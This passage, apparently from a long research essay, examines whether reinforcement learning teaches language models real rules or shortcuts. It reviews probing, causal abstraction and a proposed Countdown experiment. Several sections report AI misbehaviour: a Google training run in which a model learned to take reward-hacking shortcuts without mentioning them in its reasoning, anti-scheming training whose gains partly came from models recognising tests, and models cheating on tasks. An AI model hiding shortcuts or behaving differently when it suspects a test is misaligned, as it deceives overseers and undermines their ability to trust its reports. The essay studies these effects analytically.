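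In the later version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in capability. A rising score under a rule-based reward is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rule, unless the same model fails to improve under a random reward. On MATH-500, the rule-based reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than the random reward did.

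Correct rewards do teach the model something. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, the correct reward had a clear advantage, while the others changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With the correct reward, the model used code more at first, as it did with the other rewards, but then used it less as it got better at reasoning in words. Subtracting another reward's gain from the correct reward's gain may therefore understate what the correct reward taught, because the two models ended up solving problems differently.

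### Scoring the steps

All of these rewards depended only on the final answer. A process reward scores the individual steps, to which the rules apply, so it might seem more likely to teach the rules. The scores come from a process reward model, which takes the question, the steps so far and a new step, and outputs a number for the quality of the new step. This model is usually a neural network trained on examples of good and bad steps, so we can also ask whether it applies the rules.

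Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, used one such scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, to select reasoning steps rather than to train models. They had seven models each write five candidates for each step and kept the highest-scoring one. This raised the accuracy of ordinary mathematical models by as much as 75% in relative terms. It did not help the three reasoning models, and in some cases lowered their accuracy, by up to 14%.

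To find out why, the researchers trained probes to predict the scorer's output from its activations at each layer. For steps by ordinary models, probes on the early layers predicted almost nothing, and the best predictions came from the second half of the network. For steps by reasoning models, the probes explained more than 60% of the variation in scores from the second layer onwards. That is very early for a network to have determined whether a mathematical step is valid, so the scorer may have been responding to surface features of the text.

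An analysis with sparse autoencoders gave a similar result. Of 32,768 features in a middle layer, 50 were consistently more active on text written by reasoning models. The researchers judged that 40 of these responded to formatting, such as spaces, punctuation and special characters, and only 10 to mathematical content or the structure of a mathematical argument.

This evidence is suggestive, but the way Dontsov and colleagues selected the features weakens it. They looked for features that distinguish one group of models' writing from another's, and we would expect such a search to find differences in style. Features that detect invalid steps might be equally active on both kinds of text, and the search would then have missed them. The researchers also did not switch off the 40 features to see whether the scores improved.

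If the scorer does respond to formatting, using it as a reward would be risky. Yeung and Ramaswamy's Countdown models were trained to optimise a similar score from a probe, and they learned to raise it by writing in the right style.

A formal checker removes this particular doubt because it does not respond to style. Lean, for example, is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in its own language. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* compared rewarding only complete proofs with also using Lean's results for individual steps, including which step failed first. The step-level version did better in most settings.

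The answer-only reward already enforces the rules of inference, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The Countdown graders, by contrast, give full marks to a trace with a false line. Comparing the answer-only reward with step-level verdicts is therefore less a test of adding rules than it appears. The step-level verdicts add the location of the mistake, so that training does not also discourage the valid steps before it. Lean does the checking in both versions, so a better score does not show that the model checks its own steps.

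### Paying a model to state a rule

Another approach is to make the model write down a rule before it answers. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) tests this on questions about what people in short stories believe and will do. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a colleague replaces it with almond milk while she is busy. The model has to predict what Noor will do. A suitable rule is that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use the pitcher for the latte.

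The researchers compared four kinds of training on five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These are the average results on four collections of such questions:

| Training | What the model writes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer only | 45.5% |
| None | Rule, then answer | 52.4% |
| Imitation | Answer only | 66.7% |
| Imitation | Rule, then answer | 61.4% |
| GRPO | Free reasoning, then answer | 67.0% |
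| GRPO | Rule, then answer | 74.2% |

Models trained to imitate rules did worse than models trained to imitate answers alone, but the rules helped when the models were trained with reinforcement learning. The rules were shorter than free reasoning, averaging 25 tokens instead of 52, but brevity was not the main reason for the gain. On HiToM, the hardest collection, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 44.4% with free reasoning, 46.1% with shortened reasoning and 60.0% with rules.

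The reward gave the model little incentive to write true rules. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2. Formatting added or subtracted half a point, but the rule only had to contain the word "if" followed by some text. A response with the rule "If it rains, then it rains" and a right answer would therefore score 2.5, compared with −1.5 for a response with a perfect rule and a wrong answer.

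To test whether the rules contained useful information, Oh and colleagues gave them to another model, GPT-4o-mini, along with the story. Its accuracy generally rose with rules from models of three billion parameters or more, but fell with rules from the two smallest models. Yet writing rules had usually improved the small models' own accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, for instance, scored 48.9% on HiToM with rules and 32.2% with free reasoning. A model can apparently benefit from writing rules that make another model less accurate.

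The transfer from larger models is weaker evidence than it appears. The rules are specific to each story, and the one about Noor practically contains the answer. GPT-4o-mini may simply have copied the other models' conclusions, which were usually right for the larger models and more often wrong for the smaller ones. A better test would replace a model's rule with one that implies a different answer and check whether the model follows it. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not check whether a rule is correct or whether the model uses it.

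### Training a model to recall a policy

The rules about Noor were the model's own. In deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI described in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, people write the rules in advance as a safety policy. The policy sets out, for example, which requests the model should refuse and how. In earlier methods, people or other models used the policy to label good and bad answers, and the trained model had to infer the policy from the labels.

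Deliberative alignment has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request with the relevant part of OpenAI's policy and writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy. A second model, which can also see the policy, selects the good examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to reproduce the reasoning, so the model has to recall the policy. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a judge model compares the final answers with the policy. The judge does not see the chain of thought in this stage, because OpenAI wanted to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

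OpenAI also trained versions with only one of the two stages. Both were safer than a version without safety training, but less safe than the full version. In another test, a model trained only on plain English requests also became better at handling requests in other languages or in code. This suggests it had learned more than the wording of forbidden requests, though a general habit of refusing anything that seems dangerous might transfer the same way.

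Neither stage establishes that the model uses the policy to decide its answer. The first trains the model to write reasoning that cites the policy, but a model can learn to imitate citations as it learns any other style. The second rewards answers that comply, regardless of how the model reached them. When such a model quotes the right clause, this shows only that it has memorised the clause. A model can also follow a rule without stating it, as the loan model did.

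OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried the method on a different kind of rule in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained o3 and o4-mini to recall and reason about principles such as taking no covert actions. In tests designed to elicit such actions, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

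Here the models mostly obeyed the rule they had learned to cite, but they also became more likely to write that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen such remarks, and more common when they removed them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests rather than from the principles.

A policy citation in the chain of thought also proves less about how a model reached its answer when the model has more control over what it writes there. The model could cite a policy because the situation calls for a citation, but base its answer on something else. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, according to a benchmark created after Google released the model.

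### A penalty on written reasoning

OpenAI's decision to hide the chain of thought from the judge looks sensible in the light of an accident at Google. In one of its training runs, a penalty for shortcuts (here meaning reward hacking) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened, in a passage that Cheng quotes:

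| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are typical of shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but the model learned to mention them less often. If it took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them without mentioning them, and the 26% rise in typical features means it took 126 at the end, then about 46 of those would be unmentioned and 80 openly mentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The use of words associated with shortcuts fell much more than that, so when the model did mention a shortcut, it probably did so more briefly or vaguely.

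Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. The passage doesn't give the number of shortcuts in the comparison run, so we can't tell whether the penalty also contributed to the 26% rise, since shortcuts often become more common during reinforcement learning just because they earn reward.

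The result fits the string-rewriting experiment's formula, under which GRPO discourages whatever is more common in low-scoring attempts. If admitting a shortcut lowers the score but taking one silently does not, training removes the admission.

The Google run had at least two pressures, one towards taking shortcuts and one against mentioning them. Most training runs have more. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure separately how much each pressure makes a given trait more common. Such measurements could show whether a rule in the reward, or something correlated with it, caused a change in behaviour.

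They would also help with more encouraging results. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How reassuring this is depends on how the evaluators detected cheating. In Google's run, a count of the shortcuts acknowledged in the model's output would have shown an improvement while the solutions were getting worse.

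## Why internal symbolic structure is easier to claim than to show

Measurements of a model's internals can mislead researchers, much as counting how often a model admits to taking shortcuts can. A probe can be 97% accurate, or an algorithm can fit a network's behaviour perfectly, even if the model doesn't use the symbolic structure that researchers infer from the result.

### Readable information and used information

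When a probe reads a property from a model's activations, some of its success may be due to the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

For comparison, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always get tag 12 and "run" tag 31. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising the tag for each word. They call predicting these random tags a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

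| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learns random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

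Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task gives it only one random tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity was misleading. The paper's prompt-based method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that activations can make it easy to tell which word is present, which is most of what a method needs to memorise random tags. Low selectivity therefore leaves a result ambiguous, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, and does not prove that the information is missing.

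A probe of a reasoning model needs a control that rules out the shortcut the probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

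Even a highly selective probe does not show that the model uses the information, as Nagar and Tan's impossible tic-tac-toe boards illustrated. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

### An algorithm that fits and an algorithm the model runs

Causal abstraction is a theory of what such interventions can establish. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language for research on model internals, and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to how a model works inside. The theory treats an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A network implements the algorithm if changing the network's version of a variable has the same effect as changing that variable in the algorithm.

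Suppose a network sees four items and has to decide whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the two results. To test whether the network has a variable for the left pair, researchers use an interchange intervention:

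| Input | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A A B C | Yes | No | No |
| Source: D E F F | No | Yes | No |
| Base, with the left-pair variable from the source | No | No | Yes |

They run the network on both inputs, then replace the base run's activations that supposedly hold the left-pair variable with those from the source run. If the network follows the algorithm, the answer should now be yes, although it was no for both inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

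The right activations are hard to find because a network may spread one variable over many neurons. Researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, then convert the result back into activations. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because they assume that networks store concepts along straight directions.

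Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is uninformative without such a restriction, because some map will perfectly fit any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof needs a few technical assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations in every layer and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output. Roughly, a powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself, by identifying the inputs from the activations, computing the algorithm's answer, and setting the activations so that the network gives that answer.

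The experiments included networks that could not perform the task. In one experiment, a language model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible map, this algorithm fitted untrained language models 100% of the time. One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with a flexible map the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly from the start.

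The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that researchers can find it by training. In the experiment with pairs of items, the trained maps stayed at about 50% for one of the three algorithms, probably because they were not powerful enough. In the experiment with names, the maps worked on new sentences but failed on names missing from their training data. Testing on new items is therefore a useful control, as is repeating the analysis on an untrained network. Linear maps were better at distinguishing trained from untrained networks, since they came close to a perfect fit only for the fully trained model and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

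### Spurious matches with simple maps

A simple map is not a complete safeguard. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. A direction n in the model's activations controls the verb. The model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. The model also has a neuron g that equals −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Nothing later in the network uses g, so it cannot affect the output.

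An alignment map can rotate these two coordinates by 45 degrees:

u = (g + n)/√2

w = (g − n)/√2

Suppose n is −0.5 for both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter". If we copy u from the second phrase into the first, keep w, and convert back, n becomes +0.5. The model now writes "are" after "the man next to the counter", as if it had a rule that women take plural verbs. This happens because the map carried information from a neuron that doesn't affect the model's output into a direction that controls it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

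The mistake is easy to notice in this example because the unmodified model writes "is" after "the woman". Researchers usually test algorithms that already agree with a model's ordinary answers, so they would not get this warning. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found parasite features in real models, in verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that such a match does not determine where in the network a variable is.

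The same mistake could easily happen with the Countdown model. Lee and colleagues found a direction that changes the model's verdict on an attempt. The model's activations probably also differ between attempts that use each number once and attempts that repeat a number. A trained map could link this difference to the verdict direction and make the model appear to test the number constraint, even if the difference normally has no effect on the verdict. The claim about symbol abstraction heads is less vulnerable to this mistake because Yang and colleagues tested it by copying activations directly, without training a map to find the variable.

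### Features written as if-then rules

Other researchers look for rules without choosing an algorithm in advance. In *Soundness-Aware Level*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) extracted millions of candidate rules from seven base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to know why some base models gain much more than others from reinforcement learning.

They trained a sparse autoencoder for each model on mathematics questions and the model's own answers, and had a language model describe each feature. They then counted which features occur together. If features P₁ and P₂ are usually followed by feature C in later layers, they write this as the rule "if P₁ and P₂, then C". The probability of the rule is

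p = (number of texts with premises and conclusion + 1) / (number of texts with premises + 2)

If the premises occur in 98 texts and the conclusion also occurs in 88 of them, p is 0.89. Finally, DeepSeek-R1 read the feature descriptions and graded each rule as strict (a necessary truth), plausible (a good rule of thumb) or noise. These are examples from Qwen2.5-7B:

| If a text contains | Then it contains | Grade | Probability |
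|---|---|---|---|
| The symbol ≡ and a variable a | Algebraic equations that end in a result | Strict | 0.98 |
| Steps such as "solve for x" and the word "which" | "Divide both sides" | Plausible | 0.90 |
| The start of a formula and a formula marker | "According to the problem" | Noise | 0.29 |

In the Qwen model, strict rules mostly had high probabilities and noise had low ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, most rules had high probabilities whatever their grade. The Soundness-Aware Level (SAL) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far apart the probability distributions for the three grades are. It was 0.201 for the Qwen model and 0.058 for Llama.

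SAL predicts the results of later training well. Wu, Pan and colleagues fitted the formula

error rate after reinforcement learning = exp(−4.25 · SAL^1.09)

which gives an error rate of about 48% for the Qwen model and 83% for the Llama model. When they fitted the formula to six models and predicted the seventh, it still explained 87% of the variation. That is a useful result, since nobody has to run the reinforcement learning or supply problems with known answers.

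However, a simpler measure did at least as well. Ranking the seven base models by their MATH500 accuracy before reinforcement learning gave the same order as their average accuracy afterwards, while SAL swapped one neighbouring pair. Both measures may reflect how much mathematics a model saw in pretraining. Seeing more would give it cleaner features on mathematical text and help it benefit from reinforcement learning.

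The if-then form comes from the researchers, who counted which features appear together and wrote the results as rules. Features can appear together without the model applying a rule of inference, just as newspaper articles that contain "penalty" and "goalkeeper" usually contain "match". The grades also come from outside, because DeepSeek-R1 judged descriptions that a language model had written, without testing what the features do. Wu, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that even the strict rules are reliable associations rather than theorems, and that they did no interventions to establish cause and effect.

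Two technical problems also call for caution. First, the formula printed in the paper does not match its description, though this may be a misprint. As printed, it counts a text in favour of a rule whenever the premise features are active more often than the conclusion feature, so a rule could score highly even if its conclusion never appeared. Second, the autoencoders had a normalised error of 0.65 to 0.80. If this uses the usual scale, on which always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1, the features leave out most of the variation in the model's activations.

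### Convincing labels for random networks

The feature descriptions also need a control. In the usual test, a language model describes a feature from examples and then predicts which new texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025).

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random parameters. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained networks. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a feature might respond to one particular word and be easy to describe. But a random network has learned nothing, so a good description does not show that a feature is part of a learned rule. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely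 running the same analysis on random networks. For SAL, that would mean extracting and grading rules from an untrained network that reads the same texts.

Interventions can reveal differences between features that descriptions miss. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that changing randomly generated features, even in late layers, had no interpretable effect on a model's output.

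Researchers can also give attention heads labels that go beyond the evidence. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, switched off each of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B in turn. They kept 46 whose removal damaged the model's predictions much more on olympiad-style problems than on simple arithmetic. They call these heads "reasoning-sensitive" but say they have not verified a causal pathway.

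Chen, Jiao and colleagues used GRPO to test whether the problems that activate the heads most are the best training data, as we might expect if the heads carried out the model's reasoning. Training on the problems that activated the heads least raised accuracy on school mathematics by 2.0 points more than training on random problems did, compared with 0.4 points more for the problems that activated them most. With five runs of each kind, these differences are uncertain, but they don't support the prediction. Selecting problems by their effect on 46 other heads gave average scores similar to selecting those that activated the "reasoning" heads most, though results varied more from run to run.

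### Programs outside the network

Some claims about symbolic AI concern a whole system, not just the language model within it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with programs that manipulate symbols. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count language models that use code interpreters as one form of this combination.

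Belle and Marcus complain that when a language model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, people credit the model with the reasoning and forget the program. They have a good case, because the whole system does manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and this often makes its answers more reliable. They also argue that replacing one variable with another, and using symmetry and transitivity, are hallmarks of logical reasoning, and that a separate solver is therefore unavoidable. To show that a solver is unavoidable, they rely on the failures of models from 2025 and earlier, and those models were much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

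People who want to add symbolic engines to language models can still doubt that the networks already contain symbolic structure. They want to add these engines because, they write, language models have no "inbuilt symbolic manipulation engines". Their critics disagree with them mainly about design. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". Whether engineers should add such an element is a separate question from whether a trained network has developed one.

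Belle and Marcus mention but do not pursue the question of whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. The difference matters here because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so the model has to supply the rules of the task. A model that writes a correct program for a new puzzle can at least express the rule in code. A logic solver or proof checker already contains rules of inference, and the model only has to give it something to work on.

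The most impressive examples are mathematical proofs. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the company's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean has certified the proof and human experts have understood it.

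The proof is correct, but Lean would have certified it just the same if a person had found it. The certificate therefore shows that the proof obeys the rules, but not how the model came up with the steps. A system that can submit many candidates to a checker can also succeed with a model that usually breaks the rules.

Random steps would almost never add up to a long proof of an open conjecture, so the model must be very good at proposing steps. It could do this by checking each step internally, or by predicting well which steps tend to work. To learn more about the model itself, researchers would have to look at its proposals before the checker responds, and see how often they are valid and what kinds of mistakes they contain.

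### When a symbolic description is useful

A model without tools might still manipulate symbols internally and put the results into words. Kempt and Lavie (2026) consider this possibility in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, under the heading "Hidden Neurosymbolism?". They find it implausible for much of the reasoning that models already do well, because the written steps would have to correspond closely to the underlying computation, but they leave the question open. Their own argument does not depend on the answer, since they hold that a system can reason by imitating how people think through a problem, without understanding the symbols involved.

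Defenders of symbolic interpretations can reply that the standards in this debate are unfair. Every mechanism has to be described at some level, and people describe some patterns of voltage in a laptop as numbers and some changes in those patterns as addition. If we accept that description, we cannot reject a rule in a neural network merely because researchers wrote the description.

Some descriptions of what a network computes are better than others. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out decades ago that if any matching between physical states and program states is allowed, saying that an object runs a program becomes trivial. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates this to neural networks, where unrestricted matching would let every network implement every algorithm. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations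 Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, which is correct but not very useful.

A symbolic description is useful when it is much shorter than a list of cases and predicts what will happen in cases beyond those used to construct it. With a vocabulary of 500 words, there are 249,500 ways to fill an ABA pattern with two different words. A lookup table needs an entry for each. The rule "repeat the first item" covers them all and also predicts how the network will answer when researchers swap the roles of words they have not tried before. If those predictions hold in a trained network and fail in a random one, the rule describes something about the trained network that the lookup table does not.

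The description also has to explain the model's behavior better than simpler descriptions do. We could say that the Countdown model verifies its solutions, or that it compares the last number on the line with the target. Both descriptions fit the cases where it accepts a correct solution, but only the second explains why it rejected 87 − 38 − 3 after miscalculating the result.

A description can be useful without being exact. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses when an approximation explains more than a more accurate causal account. For example, saying that a model carries digits but gets 2% of borderline carries wrong could explain its long addition better than a complete record of the neurons involved, provided that the errors do occur on borderline carries.

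The rules behind SAL have not yet passed this kind of test. Wu, Pan and colleagues illustrate their method with the rule that a square root sign and a 4 lead to a 2. If the model uses this rule, switching off the features for the root sign and the 4 should weaken the feature for 2. They avoided such experiments partly because another rule, such as one for 1 + 1, could still activate that feature. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing texts where nothing else would activate it.

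## An experiment that would separate rules from shortcuts

A correct solution to a Countdown puzzle must reach the target and use each number exactly once. Researchers can test these rules separately by choosing cases where only one of them could change the verdict. Lee and colleagues found a mechanism for the first rule, but it is still unclear whether their model checks the second. Researchers could settle much of this by training copies of one base model under different rewards and testing each copy on both rules.

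### Five models from one starting point

| Model | Training |
|---|---|
| Base | None |
| Correct grader | GRPO, with a reward for reaching the target and using each number exactly once |
| Target-only grader | GRPO, with a reward for reaching the target, even with repeated or missing numbers |
| Random reward | GRPO, with a reward that depends on a virtual coin |
| Imitation | Supervised training on successful traces from the correct-grader model |

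The target-only grader should require each answer to use at least two numbers, all taken from the puzzle. Otherwise, a model could answer "28" whenever the target is 28.

The two graders also have to disagree often enough to produce different models. They will rarely disagree if the base model nearly always uses each number once. In some training problems, the researchers should therefore start the chain of thought with an attempt that reaches the target by breaking the rule, such as 14 + 14 = 28. The model can then keep searching or submit this attempt, which earns the full reward under one grader and nothing under the other.

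The experiment must also vary the prompts. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the jack, queen and king each counted as 10, then tested them with those cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitation lowered it to 3.4%.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of this failure to training prompts that never changed. Their Llama model, trained to imitate answers, solved 71% of puzzles under the training rule but none when the face cards counted as 5. When the prompt gave a new value but the scorer still used 10, the model solved 68%, so it had learned to ignore the instruction. Varying the rule during training raised success with the value 5 to 64%. Imitating full chains of thought raised it to 91%,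 slightly above the 87% for reinforcement learning.

Countdown training should therefore include more than one rule. Some prompts could let the model leave out a number, and the correct grader would then apply that rule. The researchers should train all four copies on the same mixture of prompts and leave out the rule saved for the test.

The researchers should also match the models on accuracy, since a model that solves more puzzles may look more rule-governed on every measure. Li and Webb did this by measuring most of their networks when each first reached 95% accuracy. In this experiment, the researchers could save frequent checkpoints and compare those that reach the target equally often. The random-reward model might never become as accurate as the fully trained correct-grader model, so they should compare it with an early checkpoint of that model.

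### Behaviour under new names and a new rule

For the behavioural tests, the researchers write the attempts themselves and record how strongly the model prefers "this works" to "not 28". All five models get the same worked examples in the prompt, so that they use the same format. With the numbers 20, 14 and 40, four attempts separate the constraints:

| Attempt | Reaches 28 | Uses each number once | Correct verdict |
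|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| 14 + 14 = 28 | Yes | No | Reject |
| 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 | No | Yes | Reject |
| 40 + 14 + 14 = 68 | No | No | Reject |

A model that only compares the last number with the target will accept the second attempt. The test then repeats with invented names for the numbers, such as "wug" for 14, so the attempt reads "wug + wug = 28". This keeps the arithmetic but removes familiar strings.

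Next, the prompt changes the rule so that each number may be used once or twice. With the numbers 4, 6 and 9, the attempt 4 + 4 + 6 + 9 = 23 is now valid for a target of 23, but 4 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 9 = 27 is still invalid for a target of 27 because it uses 4 three times. A model that has only learned to reject any repeated number will reject both. The researchers should also score the answers by the old rule, as Lin and colleagues did, to see whether a failing model is ignoring the new one.

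### Reading which numbers are used up

The next step is to train probes to predict, at each point in an attempt, whether a particular number from the puzzle has already appeared in it. Control tasks with random labels would show how much a probe can memorise. The probes also have to work on numbers missing from their training data. The comparison should hold position constant, because more numbers have already appeared by later positions.

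The researchers should apply the probe both at the end of the prompt and throughout the written reasoning. Before an attempt begins, the probe should do no better than chance, since the researchers choose the attempt independently of the puzzle's wording. If it does better, the test set contains an unintended clue. The researchers can also use a second probe to look for the solution itself at the end of the prompt, where a memorised answer might already be readable.

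Even a good probe would not show that the model uses the information it detects. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that in six models given a counting task, a probe could read the count from the activations at every depth tested, but the models did not use the direction it read from to produce their answers.

### What each explanation predicts

The heuristic in this table is "reject any attempt that repeats a number", which is a plausible shortcut because most puzzles give three or four different numbers.

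| Measurement | Explicit rule-checking | Matching the target | Heuristic against repeats | Memorised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names for the numbers | Little change | Little change | Possibly worse | Much worse |
| Each number allowed twice | Accepts a second use, rejects a third | Accepts both | Rejects both | Favours answers from training |
| Probe for used numbers, during the attempt | Beats the controls | Need not beat them | May beat them | Need not beat them |
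| Probe for the solution, before any reasoning | Not expected to work | Not expected to work | Not expected to work | Works on familiar puzzles |
| Patching whether a number is still available | Verdict flips | No change | No change | No consistent change |
| Removing the parts that track number use | Accepts repeats, still rejects missed targets | No such parts | Accepts repeats, still rejects missed targets | No such parts |
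| Removing the parts that compare with the target | Repeats still count against an attempt | No verdict left to make | Repeats still count against an attempt | Familiar answers survive |

The two ablation rows can show that a model has two separate checks, but they do not distinguish explicit rule-checking from the heuristic. Finding out what the second check does requires the changed rule and the patching test. A model may also combine several of these procedures, and then its results will fall between those in the columns.

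Comparing the five models would help show where a mechanism came from. If the base model's verdicts flip as often as the correct-grader model's, pretraining probably supplied the mechanism. If verdicts flip only in the correct-grader model, that is good evidence that its reward taught the rule. If the imitation model does equally well, the traces were enough to teach the rule, and reinforcement learning itself was not required.

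The random-reward model shows how much of an improvement does not depend on having a rule in the reward. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, training with correct, wrong and random rewards improved answers to the same questions on an uncontaminated test. The paper also describes copying activations from a model trained on spurious rewards into its base model, and locates the retrieval of memorised answers around layers 18 to 20. Copying activations between the Countdown models in a similar way could show which layers account for differences between models trained with different graders.

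### A worked patching result

The patching test needs two puzzles that differ only in whether a number is still available. The first puzzle supplies 4, 4 and 6, and the second supplies 4, 6 and 6. Both have the target 14, and the researchers write the attempt 4 + 4 + 6 = 14 in each. The attempt is valid in the first puzzle but becomes invalid at the second 4 in the second puzzle, which supplies only one 4. The attempts are identical and both puzzles supply one number twice, so the model can't tell the puzzles apart from the attempt alone or by looking for a repeat in the prompt.

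The researchers record the activations at the second 4 in the first puzzle and copy them to the same place in the second. If these activations encode whether the number is available, and the verdict depends on that, the model should accept the attempt. Patching only at the verdict would show less, because the activations there may already contain the decision. The researchers should still test every position in between, since the model might not check availability until the end of the line.

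For comparison, they also copy activations from unrelated puzzles in which the number is used up, as it is in the receiving puzzle. The rule predicts no change here, so any flips are due to general disruption.

Suppose that the verdict flips as the rule predicts in 150 of 200 pairs, and in 20 of 200 with the random donors (these numbers are invented). The rates are 75% and 10%, a difference of 65 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

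√(0.75 × 0.25/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.037

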